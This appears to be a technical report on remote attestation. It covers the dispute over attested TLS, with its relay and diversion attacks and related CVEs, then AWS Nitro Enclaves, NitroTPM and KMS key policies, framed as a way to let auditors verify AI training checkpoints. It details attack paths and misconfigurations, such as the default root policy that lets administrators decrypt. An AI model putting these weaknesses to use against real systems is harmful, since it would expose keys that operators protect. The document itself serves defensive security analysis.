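The two August flaws in Cocos AI differ from the March one. A verifier that accepts empty report data skips the comparison between the evidence and the public key, so an attacker would presumably not need to steal a key. This programming error can occur in any design, including one that attests after the handshake.

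In July the dispute spread to the IETF draft. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was declared vulnerable on July 17, and its repository was archived five days later. The draft's authors withdrew it on July 23. On September 4, Privasys archived its code for attesting during the handshake and switched to attesting after it.

Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. They add that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Cocos AI, nobody used formal methods in that review. Later in September, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed the Contrast flaw as CVE-2026-100835, which suggests that version 1.16.0 fixes it. Two Privasys flaws, both rated critical, followed on October 9. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268*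 (2026) covers older releases of Privasys's enclave operating system, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) covers its client library before version 0.5.0.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) connects CVE-2026-33697 with Meta and Contrast, but the CVE entry lists only Cocos AI. Sardar and colleagues count fourteen published advisories and catalogue entries, but three of these, from Cocos AI, the CVE catalogue and the European Union's catalogue, record the same Cocos AI flaw. Another, for Contrast, concerns a policy that misses some substituted container images, which is a different problem from tying evidence to a connection.

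The paper also compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Several hardware attacks in the comparison have lower scores, and two, TEE.fail and Wiretap.fail, have none. The comparison is weak support for the conclusion, because an attack without a score may still be severe, and an attacker may obtain the TLS key through a hardware attack.

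### The case for attesting during the handshake

The best argument for the approach that Sardar now opposes is in *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025). The paper presented TLS+RA, which keeps the CA's certificate and adds evidence beside it, with the two proofs intended to fail independently. If someone steals the certificate key, the evidence should still show that the connection ends in the right software. If someone steals the attestation key but cannot break into the TEE, the certificate should still show whose server it is.

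In TLS+RA, the server puts a hash in the report data that covers the handshake messages, the client's nonce and the shared secret g^xy. An attacker between the client and the TEE has to run a separate connection with each, and the two connections have different shared secrets. The hash from the TEE therefore fails the client's check, even if the attacker has the certificate key. Gu and colleagues also conclude that stealing the certificate key is not enough to defeat TLS+RA. The ProVerif study does not show that TLS+RA is insecure, because none of the study's seven choices includes the shared secret.

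TLS+RA adds no extra messages to the handshake. On an AMD SEV-SNP machine, the hardware took 6 milliseconds to produce a report, and the handshake took about 5% longer than ordinary TLS with a network delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction. Attesting after the handshake more than doubled the connection time at delays of 10 milliseconds and above. The prototype needed a change to OpenSSL, because the library doesn't give applications access to the shared secret before the handshake ends.

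Markus Rudy, who works on Contrast, measured much longer times in a deployed product. Connecting and producing evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP and 1,020 on TDX, and checking the TDX evidence took another 340. A round trip inside a data center takes a millisecond or two, so saving one hardly matters there. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another participant in the IETF discussion, replied that the benefit depends on distance. Avoiding a round trip between continents can save as much time as AMD's SEV-SNP hardware needs.

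Rudy also found that checking evidence often requires requests to outside services, which can take longer than a handshake allows, and that the short error codes in TLS don't explain why a check failed.

### Whether the evidence needs a secret

The withdrawn draft has a successor, by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. They recommend that ordinary applications check both a CA-signed certificate and attestation, which responds to the diversion attacks. Against relay attacks, they put a new value in the evidence. In simplified form it is

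t = Hash(client's first message, server's reply)

b = F(t, Hash(pk))

where pk is the server's public key and F is a standard function for deriving values, here with no secret input. The first two messages contain new random numbers and the values g^x and g^y, so t is different for every connection. Sheffer and colleagues argue that evidence containing b can't fit any other connection, and that this protects against relaying as well as evidence signed after the handshake does.

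Sardar and colleagues disagree, because anyone who watches the connection can compute b. They think only a shared secret prevents relaying. Weinhold and colleagues had said much the same in 2025, and four of that group, including Sheffer and Mihalcea, also co-wrote the new draft.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on what the TEE will sign. If the TLS code runs inside the TEE and requests evidence only for handshakes it took part in, an attacker can compute b for a different connection but cannot get the TEE to sign it. Gu and colleagues rely on this in their system, TLSLatch, where the evidence covers only g^y, which is also public. They prove that a stolen certificate key does not let the attacker read a request, as long as the TEE attests only to values it generated and keeps the matching secrets inside. The proof is a written argument from stated assumptions, and they did not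 check it in ProVerif.

The case for the new draft is weaker if the TLS code runs outside the TEE, which the draft permits, because the machine's operator could then submit a value from any connection for signing. Sheffer and colleagues require the TEE to check that the value matches its own public key, but an attacker who has stolen the private key can build a handshake that uses the same public key. They write that their design still needs formal validation, and their August version leaves its discussion of freshness unwritten.

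### Attestation after the handshake

After the handshake, both sides can derive a value called exported keying material from the connection. The server puts this value in its report data. An attacker with one connection to the client and another to the TEE would have two different values, so the client would reject the TEE's evidence. This requires no change to TLS, and the server can produce new evidence whenever the client asks, which suits connections that stay open for days. The server can also identify the client before revealing its own firmware version, which might help an attacker choose a known weakness.

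Google, Microsoft and the confidential-computing product SCONE already attest this way. Sardar's July 2026 draft reports no known attacks on the method, but he and others were still working on a formal proof. Until they finish, the lack of known attacks may partly reflect less scrutiny. Sardar's view has changed since a 2024 conference proposal, in which he recommended attesting during the handshake for its security and low delay.

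The method also moves work from the TLS library to the application, or to a separate program in front of it, which has to block all data until the evidence passes verification. Rosomakho warned that a pause just after connecting can disrupt streaming applications more than a slower handshake. He suggested adding a small layer between TLS and the application to handle attestation and blocking, so that each application would not need its own version.

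### Faulty protocols or faulty attestation

Steve Van Lare, an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the researchers broke a way of connecting evidence to a channel but did not break attestation or the hardware. This fairly describes the relay attacks, which use genuine evidence from a working TEE. It fits the diversion attacks less well, since one of them begins with a stolen attestation key.

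Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave before giving it a secret, which it later uses to open connections. A machine that cannot produce valid evidence never receives the secret, so it cannot impersonate one that has. The decision to trust an enclave is made earlier and under more controlled conditions, when the sender can also check which machine is requesting the secret. The approach still depends on that check to get the secret into the right enclave, and on the attestation key, because an attacker who steals the key can produce evidence that looks valid.

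The two camps agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Sardar, Mihalcea, Fossati and others wrote an IETF draft on use cases that sets out shared goals. Evidence should be tied to the connection that carries it, and attestation should add to the usual authentication instead of replacing it. To prevent diversion, evidence should also be tied to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine.

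There is no agreed protocol yet. The IETF set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group, whose charter forbids changing existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives its keys. That rules out the handshake fix that Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet proposed, and favors attesting after the handshake. According to the working group's page, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group had adopted only the use-cases document by late October 2026. The successor draft for attesting during the handshake and a competing draft for attesting after it, both revised in September, were still individual proposals.

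## AWS Nitro Enclaves: the attestation document and its public-key field

The attestation document for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclave has named fields for a public key, a nonce and a timestamp, and AWS's signature covers all of them. An SGX quote, by comparison, has a single free field and no timestamp. However, the relying party has to trust AWS, which runs the machines and controls the keys that sign the document.

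### The enclave and its hypervisor

AWS rents out virtual machines called EC2 instances. A customer can split off some of an instance's memory and processors to create an enclave, which AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes as a virtual machine with its own kernel. The original instance is called the parent. Nobody on the parent, including an administrator, can read the enclave's memory. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the enclave has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way to log in. It communicates only with its parent, over a local socket, and it stops when the parent does.

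The Nitro hypervisor enforces this isolation and also signs the evidence. The first part of Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from February 2024, contrasts this with SGX, where Intel controls the attestation keys and a cloud provider runs the machines. AWS does both, so anyone who relies on a Nitro document has to trust AWS completely. The enclave protects data from AWS's customer, who controls the parent, but not from a malicious AWS.

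That may be acceptable for checkpoints. If an AI company rents its machines from AWS, an auditor who doubts the company can still use evidence that AWS signed. If Amazon trained the model itself, the auditor would have only evidence signed by the company being audited.

AWS has tried to justify this trust. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS launched in 2026 with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof concerns isolation between virtual machines. Wilson's list of proven properties does not include the protection of AWS's signing keys, on which the attestation evidence also depends.

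### The fields of the document

A program inside the enclave requests an attestation document through a device called the Nitro Security Module. It can pass in a public key, a nonce and other data. The hypervisor adds the remaining fields and signs the result. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* defines the fields:

| Field | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the hypervisor module that issued the document | Any text |
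| timestamp | Creation time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (UTC) | 8 bytes |
| digest | The hash function behind the measurements, always SHA-384 | Short text |
| pcrs | The measurements, numbered from 0 to 31 | 32, 48 or 64 bytes each |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document | Up to 1,024 bytes |
| cabundle | Certificates that connect this one to AWS's root | Up to 1,024 bytes each |
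| public_key (optional) | A public key that the enclave supplies | Up to 1,024 bytes |
| user_data (optional) | Any data that the enclave supplies | Up to 1,024 or 512 bytes |
| nonce (optional) | A number from the relying party | Up to 1,024 or 512 bytes |

The last two rows have two limits because AWS's documentation is inconsistent. The schema allows 1,024 bytes for each optional field. AWS's validation rules, which Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* reproduces, allow only 512 for user_data and nonce. A verifier that enforces the lower limit could therefore reject a document that fits the schema. Programs can avoid the problem by keeping both fields within 512 bytes, which is enough for ten SHA-384 hashes.

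AWS encodes the document in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, and signs it using COSE_Sign1, a structure with four items in order: a header that identifies the signature algorithm, a second header that AWS leaves empty, the document, and the signature. The algorithm is ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve, which gives a 96-byte signature. The whole file takes about 5 kilobytes without the optional fields, according to Gonzalez's 2023 AWS blog post, *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*.

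The signature covers the exact bytes of the encoded document. An archive should keep the original file, because decoding and re-encoding the document may produce slightly different bytes, and the signature would then fail to verify.

### What the measurements cover

AWS stores each measurement in a platform configuration register (PCR), a term it borrows from Trusted Platform Modules. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines six for enclaves:

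| PCR | What the hash covers | When the customer can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The enclave image | On building the image |
| 1 | The Linux kernel and startup files | On building the image |
| 2 | The application | On building the image |
| 3 | The parent's IAM role, which sets its permissions within AWS | On choosing the role |
| 4 | The parent's instance ID | After launching the parent |
| 8 | The certificate of whoever signed the image | On signing the image |

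An image contains a kernel, the kernel's command line and at least two ramdisks, which are archives of files that the enclave loads into memory. Trail of Bits gives these formulas, in which H is SHA-384, z is 48 zero bytes and ‖ joins two strings:

PCR0 = H(z ‖ H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ all ramdisks))

PCR1 = H(z ‖ H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ first ramdisk))

PCR2 = H(z ‖ H(remaining ramdisks))

PCR3 partly fills a gap in RA-TLS, where the evidence identifies the program but not whose machine it runs on. A relying party who knows the full name of a role can compute the expected PCR3 and confirm that the parent had that role. The name includes the owning AWS account's number, so PCR3 would differ if an attacker diverted a connection to the same program in another account. PCR4 identifies a single parent instance, which is less convenient for a long training run because the value changes whenever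 the job moves to a new instance.

PCR8, like SGX's MRSIGNER, stays the same when the customer updates the image, so it can't exclude old versions. AWS recommends combining PCR3 and PCR8 for flexibility. An auditor who needs to know exactly which code signed a checkpoint should check PCR0 to PCR2 as well.

These six values describe how the enclave started, but a program can use other registers while it runs. According to the second part of Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from September 2024, the program can add data to such a register and then lock it. After that the register can't change, and later attestation documents include it. For example, a training program could record a hash of its configuration this way before the first training step.

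If a customer starts an enclave in debug mode or attaches a console to it, the hypervisor still issues attestation documents, but with every PCR set to zero. A verifier that checks only AWS's signature will accept these documents, whereas one that compares PCR0 with an expected hash will reject them without a separate test for debug mode.

### Separate fields for the key, the nonce and other data

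The attestation document has separate fields for the public key and the nonce, so a program doesn't need to hash them together the way Contrast does. An auditor can read the key directly from the document without needing a saved nonce.

AWS's schema describes public_key as a key for encrypting data to the enclave. The longer description at Rust Digger adds that a service can use it to check the enclave's signatures, which is what checkpoint signing requires. The same description suggests that an enclave can use user_data to sign off on a completed operation. An enclave could therefore put each checkpoint's hash in user_data and request a new attestation document for it, without having its own signing key.

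An enclave that uses a bound key could request one attestation document at the start of a run, with the key in `public_key`, a hash of the training configuration in `user_data` and a number supplied by an auditor in `nonce`. One signature covers all three, so nobody can later pair the key with another configuration. As with report data, the hypervisor copies these values into the document without checking them.

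Trail of Bits advises against RSA keys in this field where there is a choice. Elliptic-curve keys fit easily within the field's 1,024-byte limit, but keys for ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, take at least 1,312 bytes. A program using ML-DSA for long-lived signatures would have to attest a hash of the public key instead.

Trail of Bits also covers several matters that affect the private key's secrecy:

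- **Randomness.** The hypervisor gives the enclave a random-number device in addition to the processor's own instructions. Trail of Bits recommends that programs check that the kernel is using it.
- **Shared cache.** An enclave may share part of the processor's cache with its parent, and a program on the parent might be able to infer secrets from the enclave's memory accesses. A customer can avoid this by giving the enclave a whole group of processor cores with its own cache. None of the standard fields records that choice, so the enclave would have to add it to the evidence.
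- **Restarts.** Nitro has no equivalent of SGX's sealing. The key disappears when the enclave stops, unless the program encrypts it with help from an outside service such as AWS KMS and stores it elsewhere.

### Validation and the three-hour certificate

AWS describes validation in four steps:

1. Decode the CBOR and confirm that it has the COSE_Sign1 structure.
2. Extract the document. The fuller rules also check that every required field is present and has the right type and size.
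3. Verify the chain of certificates up to AWS's root certificate.
4. Verify the signature on the document with the public key in its certificate.

These steps don't compare the PCRs or the nonce with expected values, because AWS leaves that to the service's own policy.

Each document includes a copy of the root certificate, but the verifier should use its own copy. AWS publishes the root's fingerprint so that the verifier can check that copy. The root is valid for 30 years.

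The certificate for the key that signs attestation documents expires much sooner, three hours after AWS issues it, according to Gonzalez. AWS tells verifiers to check that every certificate in the chain is within its validity period. A verifier that follows this rule will therefore accept a document for at most three hours, and for less if the certificate was already an hour or two old when the hypervisor used it. After that, it will reject the document, even though the signature is still correct and nothing was wrong with the enclave.

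Gonzalez recommends checking for expiry, but the post's sample code turns the time check off. The sample reads a saved document from a file, so with the check on it would fail on any document more than three hours old. A verifier of archived documents has to make a similar exception, for example by checking that the certificates were valid at the document's timestamp. The short lifetime then limits forgery, because a thief with one signing key can only produce documents dated within the three hours that key's certificate is valid. A thief with the key of an authority higher in the chain could get around this limit.

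AWS does not use certificate revocation lists here and instructs verifiers to disable that check. Revocation would add little for a certificate that lasts three hours. It would matter more for the authorities between that certificate and the root, and AWS's rules give verifiers no other way to learn that one of those authorities' keys has leaked. The document also has no field for the hypervisor's version, so verifiers have to assume that AWS keeps the hypervisor patched. An SGX verifier, by contrast, can compare the platform's security version with Intel's published data.

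Trail of Bits recommends checking the timestamp as well as the nonce. The hypervisor writes the timestamp, and the enclave's clock may differ from it. When Trail of Bits started an enclave without its usual clock source, the date inside was November 30, 1999. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that dates a training program writes into its checkpoints match the timestamps in the attestation documents.

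### Pitfalls in images and measurements

A verifier needs to know the correct PCR values, and Trail of Bits found several ways to get them wrong. The PCR formulas join the parts of an image without marking where one ends and the next begins, so someone could move bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommends checking PCR1 and PCR2 too, since both would change.

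The AWS command describe-eif, which reports an image's measurements, reads image files differently from the hypervisor. For example, the hypervisor ignores sections beyond the number given in the file's header, while the command ignores that number. The two may therefore compute different measurements for a file that an attacker has crafted. Trail of Bits recommends building the image from source, or running it and getting the measurements from the hypervisor.

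AWS supplies some startup programs in compiled form, including the driver for the Nitro Security Module. For both the driver and the first program the enclave runs, Trail of Bits compared the hashes of the copy on an EC2 instance, the copy in AWS's public code repository and its own build from source. All three hashes differed for each program. This doesn't show tampering, but an outsider could not confirm by rebuilding that the measured programs match their published source. An auditor who relied on PCR1 would have had to trust AWS's compiled files or reverse-engineer them.

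The image also has a metadata section, which lists details such as the kernel configuration and the versions of the build tools. No PCR covers it, so anyone could edit it without changing the measurements.

PCR8 is only as trustworthy as the customer's handling of the image-signing key. AWS's standard procedure placed that key on an EC2 instance, and its instructions did not tell users to protect it with a passphrase. Trail of Bits prefers signing on an offline machine. These findings date from 2024, and AWS may have fixed some of the problems since.

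### NitroTPM and whole instances

An enclave gets processors and memory from its parent, but training a large model also takes GPUs, fast networking and storage. William Yap, an AWS product manager, explained in a talk that adding these features to enclaves would have made them increasingly like ordinary instances, so AWS brought attestation to ordinary instances instead (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). AWS released this as EC2 instance attestation in September 2025 (AWS, 2025).

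The evidence comes from NitroTPM, a device that gives an instance the functions of a Trusted Platform Module. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that NitroTPM's attestation document has the same format, root certificate and validation rules as an enclave's. The schemas differ only in that the field `nitrotpm_pcrs` replaces `pcrs`.

However, the register numbers mean different things in enclave and NitroTPM documents. PCR0 covers an enclave's whole image, but according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 are constants in a NitroTPM document so that AWS can update its early startup code. Checking only PCR0 in a NitroTPM document therefore doesn't verify any of the customer's software. PCR4 is a hash of the parent instance's ID in an enclave document and of the boot program in a NitroTPM document.

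To make PCR4 cover the rest of the software, the customer builds an attestable AMI, a type of disk image from which instances start. The coverage works in three stages:

1. At startup NitroTPM hashes the boot program into PCR4. In an attestable AMI this is one file containing the Linux kernel, its startup files and its command line.
2. The command line contains a hash of the main file system.
3. The kernel checks the file system against that hash. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends making the file system read-only, with any changes held in memory until the instance restarts.

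AWS's *Compute PCR measurements for a custom AMI* describes an AWS tool that calculates the expected values when the customer builds the image. GitHub Advisory Database's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025) reports that an early version of the tool left out PCR12, which records additions to the command line. Secure Boot restricts which boot programs can run. Without it, someone with sufficient rights in the AWS account could add an instruction that turned off the file-system check, and PCR4 would not change. Version 1.1.0 fixed this in December 2025 by adding PCR12 with an expected value of all zeros.

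The flaw would have helped the company that rents the machines, which is the party an auditor wants to check. But the attestation documents include PCR12, so an auditor with a document saved before the fix can still check that value, even if the original verifier didn't.

PCR7, a hash of the Secure Boot policy, lets a customer update an image without changing the expected value. It has the same weakness as PCR8 in an enclave.

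NitroTPM supports the machines that large training runs use. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists GPU instances such as P5, P6-B200, P6-B300 and P6e-GB200, as well as Trn2 instances, which contain Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Nitro Enclaves do not work on P6-B200 instances. AWS's list of NitroTPM registers does not mention the GPU's firmware. Yap described the GPU as inside the instance's protected boundary, so the relying party depends on AWS for the GPU too. Each document covers one instance, so a run on several hundred instances would need a document from each and some way to show that the instances worked on the same job.

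An instance is also less closed than an enclave, because it can have a network connection, permanent storage and logins. The customer is responsible for configuring the image, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*. Yap recommended leaving out remote-login software, installing only what the job needs and making all storage read-only. The attestation document identifies the image, but an auditor has to examine the image's contents to find out whether the company's engineers could get into the instance. As on SEV-SNP, the measurements stop at startup.

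The public-key field is also more restricted for NitroTPM. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) describes a command-line tool that accepts only RSA keys, the type that Trail of Bits advised against for enclaves. A checkpoint signer using this tool with an elliptic-curve key could put the key, or its hash, in user_data instead.

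## AWS KMS: releasing keys to an attested enclave

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) stores cryptographic keys for AWS customers and uses them on request. It can check a Nitro attestation document and encrypt its response to the public key in that document, so that only the attested enclave can read it. An enclave can use this to recover a signing key after a restart erases its memory. But KMS cannot require attestation before signing with a key it holds, and the account that owns a KMS key can normally change the rules for using it.

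### Envelope encryption

KMS stores its keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. The keys never leave the service, so customers send data to KMS and receive the result. KMS encrypts at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so customers protect larger files with envelope encryption. KMS generates a data key and returns two copies, one in plain form and one encrypted ("wrapped") under the KMS key. The customer encrypts the file with the plain copy, deletes that copy, and stores the wrapped one beside the file. To read the file later, the customer asks KMS to unwrap the data key.

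In AWS's setup guide for enclaves, the customer encrypts the secret data before it reaches the parent instance. The customer then attaches a key policy to the KMS key so that only the intended enclave can unwrap the data key. The parent can fetch the encrypted files but can't read them.

### One attested call

With Decrypt, the operation that unwraps a data key, an attested call works like this:

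1. The enclave generates an RSA key pair and requests an attestation document with the public key in its `public_key` field.
2. The enclave sends KMS the wrapped data key and a parameter called `Recipient`. AWS's *RecipientInfo* (2025) gives this parameter two parts: the attestation document and the algorithm for encrypting the answer. The only valid algorithm is RSAES_OAEP_SHA_256, a standard way of encrypting short messages with RSA.
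3. KMS checks AWS's signature on the document and, according to Trail of Bits, rejects documents more than five minutes old.
4. KMS checks the caller's AWS credentials and compares the document's PCRs with the conditions in the key policy.
5. KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the enclave's public key and returns it in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient`. The field that would normally hold the plain data key is empty.
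6. The enclave decrypts the answer with its private key.

The parent instance forwards every message but never has access to the plaintext data key. KMS is both verifier and relying party, so an auditor who wants the same assurance needs a saved copy of the attestation document.

The bound key in this exchange is a temporary encryption key. It must be an RSA key, so programs that use KMS can't follow Trail of Bits' advice to avoid RSA in this field. This requirement is probably why AWS's command-line tool for NitroTPM accepts only RSA keys.

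### Operations that accept attestation

AWS lists five operations that accept an attestation document, from either an enclave or NitroTPM:

| Operation | What KMS encrypts to the attested key | Possible use in a training system |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | The decrypted data | Recovering a stored key after a restart |
| GenerateDataKey | A new symmetric key | Encrypting training state before writing it to disk |
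| GenerateDataKeyPair | The private half of a new key pair | Creating a signing key that later enclaves can recover |
| DeriveSharedSecret | A secret shared with another key holder | Exchanging encrypted data with that party |
| GenerateRandom | Random bytes | Supplementing the enclave's own randomness |

GenerateDataKey and GenerateDataKeyPair also return a wrapped copy for storage. An enclave can call Encrypt, but KMS can't restrict the call by PCR, so Trail of Bits expects enclaves to encrypt with data keys instead.

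### Signing with a released key

Sign is not on the list either. KMS can sign messages with a key that never leaves the service, which would suit checkpoints, but the request format in AWS's *Sign* has no `Recipient` parameter. The policy conditions in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* apply only to the five operations above. A customer can restrict Sign to one IAM role, but any program that obtains that role's credentials can use it, including one on the parent. The signature would show that the caller had permission, but not which program made the request. It would also carry no date unless the caller put one in the message.

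The five attested operations all return secrets, whereas a signature is public and doesn't need encrypting. That may be why AWS left Sign out, although it would still be useful for KMS to check the PCRs before signing.

An enclave that needs a lasting signing key must therefore hold the private key in its own memory. It can get one in two ways:

- **KMS generates the key.** The enclave calls GenerateDataKeyPair, stores the wrapped private key outside, and unwraps it with Decrypt after each restart. The key types in AWS's *GenerateDataKeyPair* include RSA and several elliptic curves but not the quantum-resistant ML-DSA, which Sign does support.
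- **The enclave generates the key.** It encrypts the private key with a data key from GenerateDataKey and stores both in encrypted form. This works for ML-DSA too, and KMS never handles the signing key itself.

With either method, a training run can keep one public key through every restart, as it could with a sealed SGX key. But every enclave that the policy admits can obtain the same private key, and KMS can't control what an enclave does with it afterwards. If the policy admits a faulty image for one day and that image leaks the key, even the signatures from sound images become doubtful.

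The attestation document from the call doesn't link the signing key to the enclave, because it contains the temporary RSA key instead. A key pair from KMS doesn't identify the enclave that requested it either. To create the link, the enclave can request and archive a second attestation document with a hash of the signing public key in `user_data`. An auditor could then verify that an enclave running an approved image attested to the key at a certain time, but not that only this enclave held the key.

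Like a sealed key, the wrapped copy can outlast the training run. If the company changes the key policy in 2028, it can unwrap the key and sign a checkpoint that appears to come from 2026.

Deleting the KMS key after the last checkpoint would make the wrapped copies of the signing key useless, and auditors could still verify old signatures with the public key. They would need evidence of the deletion, and some reason to believe that nobody had unwrapped the signing key outside an approved enclave before then. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, could help show where the key was unwrapped, since its entries for attested requests include the PCR values. But the customer controls its own logs, so the auditor would want an independent copy made during the run.

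### Protecting the exchange with KMS

Trail of Bits reviewed the connection between enclaves and KMS in August 2026, in the third part of its series on Nitro. Several of the problems it found arise because the parent forwards the enclave's traffic and usually controls its storage.

KMS's five-minute limit on attestation documents is much stricter than the signing certificate's three-hour lifetime, but it still gives the parent time to reuse a document. The parent can attach the document to a different request because nothing in it refers to a particular one. The enclave can't prevent this by putting a hash of its request in the `nonce` or `user_data` field, because KMS ignores both. KMS encrypts its response to the enclave's key, so the parent can't read it, but the parent may be able to give the enclave a response to a request the enclave never made.

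The remedy is to start the TLS connection to KMS inside the enclave, so that the parent forwards only encrypted traffic. The enclave's image should contain the certificate of Amazon's certificate authority, and the enclave should accept no other. PCR0 then covers both the certificate and that restriction. Trail of Bits considers tampering by the parent basically unsolvable without such a connection. One reason is that `CiphertextForRecipient` uses AES in CBC mode, which hides the contents but doesn't detect changes to them.

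The TLS connection probably ends outside the hardware security modules, so a malicious AWS employee could in theory still interfere. A system that already relies on AWS to sign its evidence needs to trust AWS only a little more to accept this risk.

Attestation and TLS are separate here, as they are in some of the protocols open to relay attacks. A relay does less harm, though, because KMS encrypts the secret to the attested public key. An attacker who relays a genuine document gets back a ciphertext that only the enclave can decrypt.

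A parent that controls storage can replace one wrapped key with another. Customers can prevent this with an encryption context, a set of labels that KMS ties to a ciphertext. Decryption fails unless the caller supplies exactly the same labels. A checkpoint signer could use the training run's name and the key's purpose. The enclave must choose the labels itself, because a parent that controls them can change them along with the ciphertext. The labels shouldn't contain secrets, since they may appear in CloudTrail logs.

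An operator who can call Encrypt or GenerateDataKey on the enclave's KMS key can produce a valid ciphertext whose contents the operator knows. The operator could then cause a checkpoint signer to load a signing key that the operator also holds. The customer may need to grant these permissions during setup, but Trail of Bits recommends withdrawing them afterwards.

**Choice of KMS key.** Callers of Decrypt don't have to name a symmetric KMS key, because KMS can identify it from information stored with the ciphertext. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker may be able to alter that information and steer the enclave to an unprotected key. The enclave should therefore have the key's full name built into its image, send it with each request and check it in the response. AWS's *Decrypt* page also recommends naming the key, in which case KMS refuses to use any other. Aliases are riskier than full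 names, because the same alias can refer to a different key if the parent supplies credentials for another account.

AWS's Nitro Enclaves SDK automatically attaches the attestation document to KMS requests. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in the C version that the parent instance could use to attack the enclave, and it recommends using other libraries instead. If the parent took control of a signer's enclave, it could take the private key even if the key policy were perfect.

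**Replacing keys.** Customers can easily rotate a KMS key so that KMS starts using new key material, but this doesn't cancel data keys already wrapped under the old material. Anyone who suspects a leak therefore also has to replace the signing key and decide which earlier signatures to trust.

### Choosing which PCRs to require

A key policy can require several PCR values at once, and the document has to match all of them. The main choices differ in how many enclaves they admit:

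| Condition | Enclaves that can obtain the key | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Those running one exact image | Someone must change the policy for every update |
| PCR8 | Those running any image signed under one certificate | Old or malicious images with a valid signature also qualify |
| PCR3 | Those whose parent had a particular IAM role at launch | The code can be anything |
| PCR4 | Those on one parent instance | The condition fails when the job moves |
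| A register that the program sets | Those that recorded a particular value | The value means little unless the policy also fixes the image |

The last row could be useful in training. If a program locks a hash of its configuration into a register, as Nitro allows, the policy can require that hash before KMS releases the signing key. A run with a different configuration would not get the key.

Trail of Bits recommends a condition on PCR0, with PCR1 and PCR2 as extra protection, or else on PCR8. It also recommends one on PCR3, which stops an attacker from running the approved image on their own instance, where spying on the processor's shared cache would be easier. Prowler is an open-source tool that scans cloud settings for weaknesses, and its guidance is also to pair a condition on the image with one on where it runs or who signed it.

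AWS suggests combining PCR3 and PCR8, which suits a company protecting its own data but gives an outside auditor much less assurance. An auditor should ask for PCR0, because if the company under audit holds the image-signing key, it can sign a new image that prints the private key, run it under the right role, and satisfy both the PCR3 and PCR8 conditions.

But a policy that checks PCR0 is harder to freeze, because every bug fix produces a new image. Somebody therefore needs permission to edit the policy, and that person can also admit a bad image. PCR8 lets the company restrict edits more tightly, but then the image-signing key needs the same protection that the policy did.

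Large training runs on GPU instances would use the equivalent conditions for NitroTPM. AWS recommends PCR4 and PCR12 for an ordinary boot, or PCR7 with Secure Boot. These conditions have different names from the enclave conditions, so it is clear which meaning of PCR4 a policy uses.

### A policy that looks locked

Trail of Bits gives an example of a key policy with two statements:

| Who | Allowed operations | Condition |
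|---|---|---|
| The AWS account, written as `root` | All | None |
| The enclave's IAM role | Decrypt, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair | PCR0 matches the approved image |

In a key policy, `root` refers to the whole account, not just its root user, as AWS's *Examining the key policy* explains. The first statement therefore lets the account's administrators give any user or role access to the key through ordinary IAM permissions. KMS allows a request if one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so the PCR0 condition limits only the second statement. A role with broad permissions can call Decrypt without an attestation document and receive the plaintext.

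The mistake is easy to make because AWS includes the first statement by default. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, the statement reduces the risk that a customer deletes the last authorized user and loses control of the key. This default is sensible for most keys but defeats the purpose of a key meant only for an enclave.

Trail of Bits suggests naming a specific administrator instead of the account, or adding a rule that explicitly denies access to everyone except the root user. The administrator should be able to manage the key but not decrypt with it. AWS suggests excluding Decrypt from the account-wide statement. That stops direct decryption, but by itself it still allows the account to perform every other operation, including replacing the policy.

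Prowler can find many of these errors automatically. It flags a key meant for enclaves if any statement allows Decrypt or another sensitive operation without an attestation condition. A customer can run this check on its own account, but an auditor would need the customer's cooperation.

### Why outsiders can't fully verify the policy

Even a correct policy protects the key only until someone changes it. AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions the policy didn't originally grant them. An outsider who rebuilds the enclave's image and verifies its attestation document may still not know whether an administrator has used KMS directly to obtain the same key.

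Trail of Bits describes a partial solution in which the company publishes the policy with the enclave's source code and builds a hash of the policy into the image. Before asking KMS for a key, the enclave downloads the current policy and compares its hash with the one in the image. The attested code guarantees that the enclave checked the policy, but an administrator could change the policy afterwards.

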